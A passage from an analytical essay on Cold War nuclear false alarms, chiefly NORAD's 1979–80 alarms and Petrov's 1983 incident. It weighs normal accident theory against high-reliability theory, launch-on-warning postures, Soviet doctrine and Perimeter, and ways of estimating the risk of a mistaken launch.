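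The June 3 alarm had both of Perrow's conditions, complex interactions and tight coupling. NORAD's staff could not see the false messages their own equipment was sending, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. But the steps between a warning and a missile launch were much more loosely coupled, because officers could telephone one another, compare displays and tell crews to shut down their engines. Perrow's theory is therefore a good reason to expect more false alarms, but a weaker reason to expect one to lead to war.

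Perrow placed military early warning among the complex, tightly coupled systems on his chart of industries and organizations. But according to Financial Cryptography's *Normal Accident Theory* (2004), a blog post with extracts on the subject, he also used missile warning as an example of independent, redundant systems that gave operators a lot of information. He judged nuclear weapons as a whole more harshly, putting them with nuclear power among the technologies society should abandon. In the closing passage that appears in CAIDA's *normal accidents*, he denies that better training alone would solve the problem.

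He was also skeptical of operator error as an explanation. *Book Review*, a review of his work, summarizes his argument that if people blame operators for most accidents in one type of system, the operators may have an impossible task. In the NORAD alarms, however, the operators did well. Most of the errors were made earlier, by the people who designed the equipment and wrote the instructions.

### High-reliability organizations

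In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that did dangerous work but had few serious accidents. Their 1987 paper, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, examined flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Earlier studies had generally concluded that most organizations doing such hazardous, tightly coupled work would eventually fail spectacularly. Carriers seemed to be an exception, although their crews changed constantly and landed aircraft on a short, crowded deck. Even a very junior sailor on the flight deck who noticed a danger could stop operations.

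*High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog article, summarizes what this research led people to expect. An organization with several independent channels for communication and decisions can be more reliable than any single channel. It should give authority to the people closest to a problem and recruit staff who care about safety. It should operate and train continuously, use simulations to imagine failures, and learn from near misses as well as accidents.

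NORAD and the other command posts had many of these features. Their officers worked around the clock, received data by more than one route and practiced constantly in the routine conferences. They also recognized the false attacks within minutes, so from this point of view the alarms look like successes, much as Hart and Goldwater thought.

However, a skilled watch crew is only one part of a warning organization. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book in the same tradition, acknowledges that the units in the original research did not necessarily represent the larger organizations they belonged to. A carrier, for example, also has to house and feed about 6,000 people, and good flight operations are little evidence of how well it does this. The duty officers at NORAD and SAC had much in common with a flight deck crew, but the offices that managed contracts, refused money for a test computer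 and approved message formats did not, because they rarely had to deal with the immediate results of their decisions.

Good habits can also break down quickly. APSF (2003), an anesthesia patient safety foundation, describes how the American submarine *Greeneville* struck a Japanese fishing vessel. Two crew members whose jobs required them to question their commander's actions did not do so. The foundation says the submarine went from a high-reliability organization to a low-reliability one within hours.

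### Sagan's test and the replies

Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested the two theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's normal accident theory because the military had discipline, money and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and no accidental nuclear war had happened. If the theory explained events even there, it would probably be useful elsewhere.

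*High reliability organizations* reproduces Sagan's comparison of the theories. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 give some support to both.

| Subject | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory | The American alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders can put safety first | Safety competes with other goals | NORAD's request for a test computer failed for lack of funds |
| Redundancy | Backups make a system safer | Backups add complexity and can hide faults | The line check spread false data, and the direct feeds exposed it |
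| Training | Constant practice prepares people for trouble | People cannot train for what nobody has imagined | Officers quickly rejected the attacks but took much longer to find the source |
| Learning | Organizations learn from errors | Blame and faulty reporting get in the way | NORAD made thorough repairs, but only after repeated warnings |

Sagan thought normal accident theory explained the alarms better. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the false warnings were symptoms of more serious design problems in parts of the command system. Officials avoided that conclusion by blaming a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape, and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. Sagan also argued that the same alarms could have been more dangerous in a crisis.

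Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter about future false alerts, which shows that Brown did not think the warning equipment was foolproof. He was much more confident in the people who used it. In a memo of June 13, 1980, he wrote that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken." The officers' performance in a few peacetime alarms could not justify that much certainty.

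In a 1994 symposium, La Porte and Rochlin replied to Sagan and Perrow that Sagan had misstated their work. They said they had studied how some organizations achieved unusually good records, and had not claimed that good management could make a hazardous technology perfectly safe. This is a reasonable objection to the more optimistic version of their theory in Sagan's comparison, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a false alarm no longer counts clearly against it.

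Normal accident theory is also hard to test. Perrow did not say how often accidents should happen, so decades without an accidental war do not refute him. His supporters and opponents can both cite a false alarm that officers caught, since the warning system failed but the officers recognized the error. More specific claims, such as that a backup caused a failure or that an organization changed its behavior afterward, are easier to check.

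Leveson and colleagues criticized both schools for confusing reliability with safety. A part or a person can reliably do what the designers intended and still contribute to an accident. On June 3, for example, SAC's duty controller followed his instructions and so sent crews to their aircraft because of a false warning. In a related paper, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue that the high-reliability research is of limited use for complex, high-risk systems and recommend analyzing the system as a whole. For June 1980, this would mean looking at the chip, the line check, NORAD's displays and SAC's instructions together.

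### The line check

The June 1980 alarms are an example of redundancy causing trouble, because the false data traveled in a message meant to make the warning system safer. The line checks probably had the format of an attack report because a check in the real format tests more of the system than a simple signal does. If the message arrives correctly with zeros in it, a real warning will probably arrive correctly too. But NORAD's engineers had apparently not thought enough about what the other posts would see if the check itself went wrong. The new line checks were safer but gave less evidence that a real warning would arrive correctly.

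The format was dangerous only in combination with other decisions. If NORAD had had a display of its outgoing messages, it could have told SAC immediately where the reported missiles were coming from. SAC could have compared its displays before alerting the crews if its instructions had been different. Each arrangement had worked well enough by itself, and nobody seems to have examined how they would work together after a chip failed.

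This is close to what Perrow meant by a normal accident. GAO was also right to call the failure preventable. That is compatible with Perrow's claim, which was that people would keep overlooking some combination of failures in such a system, not that any particular accident was unavoidable.

Perrow gave other examples of safety measures that caused accidents. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate the designers had added as a precaution came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed potential common-mode failures on "adding complexity to system designs." Engineers added backup parts to prevent these failures, and the backups became a major source of them. Hagen complained that all the proposed solutions added still more components.

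Some of NORAD's repairs fit Hagen's description. NORAD added monitors to the outgoing lines and built ways around the communications segment, whose failure could have stopped the entire system. Bowsher testified in 1985 that NORAD had redundant systems that could bypass the whole 427M. These backups could do less than the main system, but the failure of one segment would no longer cut off all warnings. This was an improvement, although it gave NORAD more equipment to maintain and more connections to understand.

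Other repairs, such as the new line check and the separate test site, simplified the system. Neither change depended on another device detecting an error in time.

During the June alarms, SAC had redundant direct feeds that bypassed the faulty computer. Without them, its officers would have had much more trouble recognizing the false attack, so the alarms are not evidence against redundancy in general.

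### Whether the organizations learned

The American military could act quickly after an alarm. According to Hart and Goldwater, the approvals for NORAD's Off-Site Test Facility took less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18.

Between the alarms, however, the military learned mostly about the specific failure that had just occurred. On March 14, 1980, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent another alarm like November's. Test data had entered the warning system twice in the previous ten days. In June the false data came from a different source, which the safeguards did not cover.

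The responses in June were also uneven. NORAD did not launch interceptors this time, and the National Security Archive takes this as a sign that NORAD had learned something. But SAC changed its alert instruction only after the second alert, although everyone knew by then that NORAD's equipment could send false missile reports. Without records of earlier computer faults, NORAD had little chance of noticing a pattern in smaller incidents.

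The less urgent problems lasted for years. GAO recommended in 1978 that NORAD stop using the standard computers. The Joint Chiefs lifted the requirement to use them in August 1981, but Bowsher testified that NORAD was still using them four years later. A House committee asked in 1982 for quarterly reports on the modernization, but the Pentagon considered this "a little much for us to do," and GAO found no evidence that it had sent any.

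Marshall Shulman had worried about complacency soon after the November alarm. Somebody crossed out the text of his memo, so it may never have reached Secretary of State Vance. The criticism of complacency does not apply equally to everyone. The duty officers dealt with odd readings every day, which helped them stay calm and find inconsistencies. Senior officials also took the June alarms seriously. Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious," and the Pentagon, the Air Force, the Senate and GAO all examined the warning system.

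Shulman's criticism applies better to the assurances officials gave. The State Department told the NATO allies that an earlier alert had caused the interceptors to launch in November, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert. When Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, asked about the June alarms, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told him that human judgment kept false signals from creating a danger of war. Officials could give this answer after any false alarm, however bad the equipment or procedures had been, as long as somebody had recognized in time that the alarm was false.

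Concern about appearances also affected the discussion of further inquiries. Odom reported in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (1980) that Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, thought a White House study might help politically by making the president's staff look in charge. Odom pointed out that the Pentagon had already done a large study. Decades later, in *On the Brink*, an essay on Schlosser's book, Sagan still thought American nuclear policy too often appeared to rest on the assumption that accidents would not happen.

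The Soviet military also seems to have learned more about its equipment than about how to treat the people who used it. Engineers improved Oko, but Petrov received a reprimand over the duty log. Investigators needed accurate records, so the reprimand was not necessarily just a pretext, but it was a poor way to treat an officer who had correctly reported that new equipment was wrong. Colleagues who heard about the reprimand could have concluded that passing along the computer's warning was safer for their careers than questioning it. There is no direct evidence that anyone did, and secrecy may have kept most of them from hearing about the case. It also kept American engineers from learning about the alarm for about ten years.

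## Structural causes: short decision times and vulnerable forces

The structural explanation is that short decision times and vulnerable forces were dangerous in themselves. Better management might have prevented the NORAD alarms, but a missile fired from a submarine would still have arrived within minutes, and the bombers would still have had to take off before it did.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

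Analysts often sort the harms of a technology into accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added a third category, structure, for how a technology changes the incentives and choices of the people around it.

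Their test is to imagine changing one person's behavior. If a more careful engineer or a better-intentioned user would have greatly reduced the risk, the cause was an accident or misuse. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause was structural. With an avalanche, they write, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They also mention the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. These schedules may have contributed to the First World War even though the trains ran as intended, but historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

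In missile warning, a structural cause is a feature of the situation between countries, such as short decision times or vulnerable forces, that makes errors dangerous even when each side behaves competently. An organizational failure, by contrast, is one that a country could have corrected by itself. The Air Force could have bought NORAD a test computer, but it could not have lengthened the flight time of Soviet missiles.

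The line between structural and other causes is not always clear. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the EA Forum, warns that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that calling a problem structural suggests no particular person or organization was in the wrong. That would be too generous to the officials here, who chose to put missiles in fixed silos and to write plans for launching them quickly.

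### Three premises

The structural argument has three premises. False alarms will keep happening. Vulnerable forces give a country a reason to launch before enemy warheads arrive. Short flight times limit how much its leaders can check before then. If all three are true, some risk of a mistaken launch will remain however good the equipment and staff are.

The Soviet record adds to the ample evidence that false alarms recur. On January 13, 1978, while a senior party official was visiting an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East, the unit's commander ran its working computer in training mode without telling his superiors. According to Podvig, the radar reported a missile attack from China to every higher command center, and the early-warning army canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the Soviet system also registered calibration data from an American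 missile as a real trajectory. Test data also caused NORAD's alarm of November 1979, so confusing test data with real data was not just a failing of American management.

A false alarm is dangerous only if somebody with authority believes it or cannot rule it out in time. Most false alarms are not that convincing. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the others recognized the order as a mistake. In the United States, analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas claimed that the chance of a false alarm from any one warning system was "negligible," and that the chance of two different kinds of sensor giving the same false alarm was "infinitesimal." NORAD's experience soon discredited the first claim. The second has held up better, since none of the known American alarms involved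 satellites and radars falsely detecting the same attack.

The premise about short decision times is also only partly true. Officers rejected the alarms of November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983 within minutes, so they had enough time. They might have had much less in a real war. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) describes a mid-1981 Pentagon study of an attack by Soviet submarines on American forces already on high alert. In that scenario, only 3.5 minutes would pass between the first missile leaving the water and the attacks on American command and communications, too little time for any combination of equipment and procedures to assess the warning, get a decision and send out the order.

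A decision time as short as 3.5 minutes limits how thoroughly leaders can check a warning only if they want to launch before the warheads arrive. Leaders willing to wait for explosions can keep checking for the whole flight time and longer. The argument about short decision times therefore depends mostly on how much a country would gain by launching early.

### The launch threshold

Suppose a leader has received a warning and must either launch now or wait for the impact. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. Let *B* be the loss he would avoid by launching before impact if it is real, and *L* the loss from starting a war by mistake if it is not. Launching has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, so it looks better than waiting when

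*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *L* is 100. If most of the country's forces would survive an attack, launching early might save only 5. The leader should then launch only if he is more than about 95 percent sure that the attack is real. If an attack would destroy most of his forces, launching early might save 50, and the threshold drops to about 67 percent.

A single warning is normally very far from either threshold. In the earlier illustration, also invented, the command posts evaluated about 20,000 false indications for every real attack. To overcome these odds, the leader would need further evidence many thousands of times more likely to appear in a real attack than in a false alarm. During a crisis, the daily chance of an attack might rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, and the leader would then need evidence only a hundredth as strong.

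| Loss avoided by launching early (*B*) | Threshold for *p* | Evidence needed in ordinary times | Evidence needed in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 95% | 400,000 times likelier in a real attack | 4,000 times likelier |
| 50 | about 67% | 40,000 times likelier | 400 times likelier |

Although the sensors, computers and officers are the same throughout the table, a country with vulnerable forces in a crisis would launch on evidence a thousand times weaker than a country with secure forces would need in ordinary times. This difference is the best argument for treating vulnerability and tension as causes in their own right.

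The rule depends on *p*, which nobody can measure and a frightened leader may badly misjudge. It leaves out options other than launching or waiting for impact, such as getting bombers into the air or allowing a few more minutes for radar data. Because it starts from a warning that has already arrived, it ignores whether being ready to launch makes an attack less likely. It also treats *L* and *B* as numbers on one scale, although *L* could include hundreds of millions of deaths.

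*B* could also be close to zero even if the country loses all its missiles. Odom made this objection in the fall of 1979, after the United States had put a launch-under-attack option into its war plan. He complained that the option would hit "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets. He warned that it could provoke a larger Soviet response, and that the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving later in the war. He also thought the warning system was "just not good enough." He wanted Brzezinski to ask Defense Secretary Harold Brown to cancel the option, but his memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

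### How vulnerable the forces were

A missile silo's vulnerability depends on the weapons aimed at it. In *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, Leitenberg (2026) separates soft targets on the surface, such as air bases and radars, from hard and "time urgent" ones, mainly missiles in silos. If engineers harden a silo to withstand 2,000 pounds of pressure per square inch, an attacker who could previously have destroyed it will probably need greater accuracy or a bigger warhead.

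In the early 1970s, officials in Washington agreed that Soviet missiles would eventually be able to destroy the Minuteman silos, but disagreed about when. The Pentagon expected this by the middle of the decade, while the intelligence agencies thought it would take longer. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how the Soviet buildup made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable. Podvig has since written that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike against American strategic forces. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union either. If he is right, each side feared an attack on its silos that the other was far from able to carry out.

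American submarines made the silos even less important. In 1975 analysts at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, concluded that whether the ICBMs survived did not matter enough to justify a commitment to launch them under attack. Wright (2015) made a similar case with later numbers in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. If Russia destroyed all 450 American ICBMs, the United States would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarines. Wright thought it absurd to suppose that 1,050 warheads would fail to deter Russia if 1,500 would succeed.

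The weak point in this reasoning is the command system. In 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel warned that a president might not be sure an attack was in progress until he had confirmation of nuclear explosions. By then some of the people and communications he needed could have been lost. Surviving submarines would be of little use if nobody could send them orders. The vulnerability of Washington and the command posts was therefore probably a better reason to decide quickly than the vulnerability of the silos.

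A country's ambitions also affect *B*. American planners wanted to destroy Soviet missile sites and bomber bases quickly, and in the early 1960s they counted 600 such targets. Their ICBMs would lose much of their value if they waited. Soviet planners mainly wanted to be sure of hitting a relatively small number of targets in retaliation. According to Podvig, one Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country with a plan like this has little reason to fire early, even if it would lose most of its launchers by waiting.

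### Reciprocal fear

The probability of an attack, which the threshold has so far taken as given, depends on what the other side fears. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. His example was a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

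Two nuclear powers can come under pressure to fire first even if both want peace. If one country's missiles are vulnerable, it has a reason to fire them early. The other country knows this, so it will take an ambiguous warning more seriously, and any precautions it takes will make the first country more nervous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that insecure nuclear forces could push even defensively motivated states to escalate first in a crisis.

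Each side suspected that the other might strike first. In August 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* said that Moscow considered a preemptive nuclear attack a real military option, while American strategy virtually ruled one out. In fact, the American war plan had included a preemptive option since 1960. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, nearly all the former Soviet officials said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. They had seen in satellite photographs that American silos were poorly protected and close together, and apparently took this as a sign that the missiles were not meant to survive an attack.

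Each side could also mistake the other's preparations to retaliate for preparations to attack. In the late 1970s American intelligence reported that up to 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes. State Department analysts thought this readiness encouraged the Soviets to see the ICBMs as their main retaliatory force. Odom was more worried about how little warning the United States might get. But the Soviet Union may not have deployed the equipment needed for such rapid launches until the early 1980s.

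The alarm of November 1979 could have set off this kind of exchange, because NORAD launched interceptors and the president's command plane took off, which could have looked to Soviet leaders like preparations for war. Brezhnev's protest is sometimes useful as evidence of Soviet anxiety, but it does not show that Soviet forces reacted to the American moves. He sent it three days after American newspapers reported the alarm, and the National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected anything on its own.

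After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert and begin a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official would not rule this out, but hoped that the Soviets had "the safeguards we do." His answer illustrates the structural problem that American safety depended partly on Soviet equipment and procedures that American officials knew little about.

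### The war scare of 1983

The suspicion was especially dangerous in 1983. President Ronald Reagan was building up American nuclear forces, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. In November, about six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held its annual Able Archer exercise, which this time included a full simulated release of nuclear weapons, with realistic dummy weapons on aircraft.

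The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* summarizes a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. The board concluded that Soviet leaders really believed the United States might be seeking enough superiority to strike first. They had set up a computerized system to judge objectively whether the United States was nearing that superiority. During the scare the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on alert, and the board thought its leaders planned to strike preemptively if they saw signs that NATO was preparing to attack.

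The American officers in charge of Able Archer had evidence that parts of the Soviet forces were going on unusually high alert, and they did nothing in response. The board thought their inaction had reduced the danger, but attributed it to instinct rather than "informed guidance." Raising the alert level of their own forces would have been an ordinary precaution, and it would have given Soviet officers another reason to expect an attack.

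The board's evidence had serious gaps. The board had no access to Soviet archives and interviewed no current or former Soviet officials, so it relied heavily on a defector, other informants and intercepted communications. American analysts had concluded in 1984 that the Soviet alarm was mostly bluster, and they reportedly stood by that judgment. Interviews with former officials support the view that the fear was sincere. The claim about a preemptive strike is weaker, because Podvig has found no plan for one and Soviet defense officials apparently thought it would not work.

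The tension also did not stop Petrov from dismissing his alarm. According to Podvig, he did so partly because he thought a sudden attack was unlikely, even with relations so bad. Soviet officers generally expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war. This expectation helped in September 1983, but it would have been much less reassuring during an actual crisis.

### What the United States was prepared to do

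American officials often denied that the United States had a launch-on-warning policy. In 1962 Robert McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he was secretary of defense and John F. Kennedy was president, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1969 the Nixon White House prepared to tell journalists that the idea was "dangerous and irresponsible." At the time, half the initial reports from one type of radar were false. The next year Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at the strategic arms talks, reassured the Soviets by quoting the defense secretary's hope that no administration would ever adopt launch on warning.

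Meanwhile, the military was preparing to launch on warning. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, recalled practicing it a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. On October 1, 1979, less than six weeks before the November alarm, a launch-under-attack option became part of the war plan. At first it used only Minuteman missiles, but SAC persuaded Brown that its objectives required a larger attack, and planners added bombers and submarines in the 1980s.

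President Carter's July 1980 directive on nuclear strategy stated that launch on warning was not American policy but called for planned options to do it. In his 1981 directive, Reagan stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner," but he wanted to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response. The denials were therefore accurate in a narrow sense, since the government had not committed itself to launching on warning, but it had trained crews and written orders so that a president could choose to do so.

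Blair argued that both countries came to depend on prompt launch in practice. In his view, including launch under attack in American planning weakened older safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was under way. The Joint Chiefs' definition supports him, because it required only warning of an attack, not an explosion. So does the weakness of the command system, since orders that might not get through after an attack had to go out before it. Blair also believed that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as Soviet warning systems improved.

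The evidence shows more clearly that the United States was prepared to launch its missiles under attack than that it depended on doing so. A 1978 Pentagon study concluded that launch under attack was no substitute for making the ICBMs less vulnerable. Launch under attack would have required the president and his possible successors to know the warning system thoroughly, and it would have required a way to transfer authority quickly if nobody could reach the president. According to the study, a president could decide within a few minutes but should not have to. Defense Secretary Harold Brown accepted the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence.

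The main argument for launch on warning was deterrence. Years before he became secretary, Brown had written that the ability to launch on clear warning would make a Soviet attack on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. A Soviet planner could not count on destroying missiles that might already have been launched. Podvig's *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006) describes another supposed benefit. A country that can launch its vulnerable missiles on warning has less reason to use them first, because it does not expect to lose them in their silos. Launch on warning may therefore ease each side's fear of a surprise attack while making a false alarm more dangerous.

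A country can get some of this deterrence without intending to launch, as long as the adversary thinks it might. For this reason, RAND's analysts recommended developing the technical capability but not announcing a policy. At a White House meeting in 1975, the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought it might even help if the United States seemed irrational. But keeping the adversary uncertain requires real missiles and practiced crews, which also make it possible for a president to launch by mistake. K. Wayne Smith, a White House analyst, thought launch on warning could also encourage one side or the other to act too soon in a crisis.

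Launch under attack probably added little deterrence for the risk it carried, because American submarines could survive an attack and retaliate. The case for it is stronger if an attack could also have prevented the submarines from receiving orders. But the 1981 study found the command system too slow and vulnerable for launch under attack to be reliable either.

### What the Soviet Union was prepared to do

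The evidence on Soviet policy is thinner, and some of the disagreement comes from translation. In a 2019 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig published notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet commission on military industry since the 1960s. Khromov distinguished three kinds of strike.

| Soviet term | When the missiles leave | English term |
|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | Before any attacking warhead arrives | Launch on warning |
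| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | After the first explosions, during the attack | Launch from under attack |
| *Otvetnyy udar* | After the attack | Retaliation after riding out an attack |

Western writers have often translated the middle term as launch on warning. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited, calls a "counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike" the main option in Soviet doctrine. Khromov, who was correcting that book, wrote in his notes that the leaders could use the minutes before impact to decide and prepare, but could order a launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

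This agrees with the way the Soviet Union built its warning system. In his history of the system, Podvig concludes that its role in nuclear operations was "rather limited." The system had to detect an attack large enough to threaten Soviet retaliation, but not an isolated launch, and the satellites of 1983 did not cover submarine missiles. A country that depended on launching before impact would probably have tried harder to close that gap. The Soviet Union invested in missiles that could be launched during an attack. It hardened the electronics and body of the R-36M2, a large ICBM, so that the missile could fly through the cloud of a nuclear explosion. Khromov recalled that this program cost as much as building the hardened silos of the early 1970s.

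Podvig's account is more convincing than Blair's for the early 1980s, but it relies heavily on one well-placed official, and a posture does not physically prevent a launch. Podvig acknowledges that the command system could technically have carried out a launch on warning once the leaders had issued the preliminary command. No single leader could have ordered this alone, according to the people who designed the system, but three frightened leaders could still have agreed to ignore their own plan.

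The Soviet case is also a problem for the simplest version of the structural argument, which is that short warning times force countries to launch early. Soviet leaders had less time than American ones because they had no forward radars, so they should have relied more on launching early. Instead, Soviet planners apparently decided that there would never be enough time to make a sound decision before impact, and designed their forces so that they would not need that time.

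### Perimeter

Leaders who wait for nuclear explosions before ordering retaliation may be killed before they can give the order. To deal with this, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system of command missiles that could send launch orders directly to the silos. When the leaders issued a preliminary command, they would also authorize a reserve command post to order retaliation, but only if its officers confirmed nuclear explosions and established that they had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post.

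Perimeter gave Soviet leaders less reason to hurry, because their deaths would not have prevented retaliation. They could respond to a doubtful warning with a preliminary command and then wait. If no warheads arrived, the conditions for launch would not have been met, and the officers at the reserve command post would not have launched.

Somebody would have had to assess the situation before the Soviet Perimeter system launched, although popular accounts call it the Dead Hand and describe it as fully automatic. Soviet planners discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, which they would have switched on during a crisis after notifying the adversary, but Podvig reports that the leadership did not support the idea and that the system never worked this way. According to the National Security Archive, Blair was still uneasy because Perimeter left launch orders to a few people and a great deal of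 automation. Those people would have had a very difficult task if an accident or a limited attack had cut communications during a crisis.

Perimeter apparently entered service only in 1985, so it cannot have reassured anyone on the night of Petrov's alarm, though the older rule about waiting for explosions could have. Neither measure did much to calm the United States, because the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures. The Americans were skeptical when it promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

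### Buying more time

The most direct remedy is to stop planning to launch before impact. In *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, Kimball (2019) wants all nuclear-armed states to rule out using nuclear weapons until they have confirmed a nuclear explosion on their soil. This would prevent a retaliatory launch caused by a false alarm alone. However, a country under attack would lose any missiles the first warheads destroyed, and the policy would remove any deterrence that came from threatening to launch them before impact.

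Taking missiles off high alert would go further, because crews would need more time to launch them even after a president gave the order. George W. Bush criticized high alert levels as a candidate, and Barack Obama promised to take missiles off high alert, but neither changed the posture as president. Obama administration officials objected that both countries might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, making the crisis worse. Wright replied that the countries would have no reason to race if both also removed launch-on-warning options from their war plans. His reply holds as long as leaders keep to those plans. A frightened government could still decide that its missiles were safer on alert, and its rival would have to guess its reasons.

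More survivable forces reduce the reason to launch early, and they require little trust because each country can build them alone. Paul Nitze, another member of the American arms control delegation, thought in 1970 that if the Minutemen became vulnerable, the United States would have to choose between a first-strike capability, launch on warning and moving its missiles to sea. He considered launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis. Submarines were a harder choice for the Soviet Union. Its former officials said they understood the American concern about large land-based missiles, but that such missiles were cheaper and Soviet geography made submarines difficult to deploy.

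New forces can also frighten the other side. The Soviet modernization program of the 1970s put missiles with several warheads into hardened silos. Podvig connects the program with a strategy of retaliating after an attack, but American officials thought it was meant for a first strike. The Soviet missiles were better protected in hardened silos, but their additional warheads made American silos look more vulnerable.

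Countries can also share warning data, so that one side can check whether the other has launched anything. This improves the evidence without changing anyone's forces. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a joint center for this in Moscow, but they never opened it. Shared data would probably be most useful against a mistake like Petrov's alarm, because American officials would know at once that they had fired no missiles. But a real attacker would also claim to have fired none, so the data would have to come from sensors that the other side trusted.

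Simpler exchanges of information can fail too. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway, and the warning system apparently gave an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar's operators probably never received the notice. Norway changed its notification procedures afterward.

### Launch postures since the Cold War

The United States kept its prompt-launch option after the Cold War. Kimball wrote in 2019 that American and Russian leaders could each fire hundreds of warheads within minutes, without waiting to confirm an explosion on their own territory. The National Security Archive concluded that year that successive American administrations had kept this option despite decades of criticism.

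Russia has since moved closer to launch on warning, at least in its published doctrine. The 2020 doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if Russia receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies. The November 2024 version extends this to reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons.

In February 2025 Podvig wrote that this language clearly allows a launch based only on data from the warning system. He doubted that such a launch had become Russia's preferred option. He thought the doctrine may be meant to keep attackers uncertain, and Russia still has the geography that led Soviet planners to wait. The working procedures are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russian leaders would still wait for the first explosion before launching.

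## Judging how close the alarms came to war

A country's launch plans matter only if a false alarm lasts long enough to reach the people who can order a launch. As far as the records show, none of the alarms between 1979 and 1983 lasted that long. How close they came to causing a war depends on what else would have had to go wrong and how likely that was.

### From a false alarm to a launch

Three things have to happen before a false alarm can start a nuclear war. A warning system reports an attack that is not happening, nobody dismisses the report in time, and leaders who believe it order a launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, divide the risk in much the same way. They use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers draw to work out which combinations of events would make a system fail. The expected number of mistaken launches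 per year is

false alarms per year × chance that nobody dismisses one in time × chance that leaders then launch.

As an invented example, suppose there are two serious false alarms a year, checks fail to dismiss one in 100, and leaders launch in response to one in 10 of those. That would mean an average of 0.002 launches a year, or one every 500 years. Halving any of the three numbers would halve that rate.

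Technical faults mainly affect how often false alarms happen, although reliable independent sensors also help officers dismiss them. Organizational failures can affect both the number of false alarms and how they are handled. Running tests on NORAD's live computers made a false alarm more likely, and under SAC's old instructions, crews started their engines before anyone had compared the displays. Short missile flight times leave less time to dismiss an alarm, and vulnerable forces give leaders more reason to launch.

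A mistaken launch requires all three events, so the danger has no single cause, and people asking different questions can correctly name different ones. An engineer asking what set off the June 1980 alarms will name the chip. A historian asking why a bad chip in Colorado could endanger anyone will name the missiles that could arrive within minutes and the plans to launch before they landed. An official who wants to prevent a repeat will look for whatever is easiest to change, such as the format of the line check.

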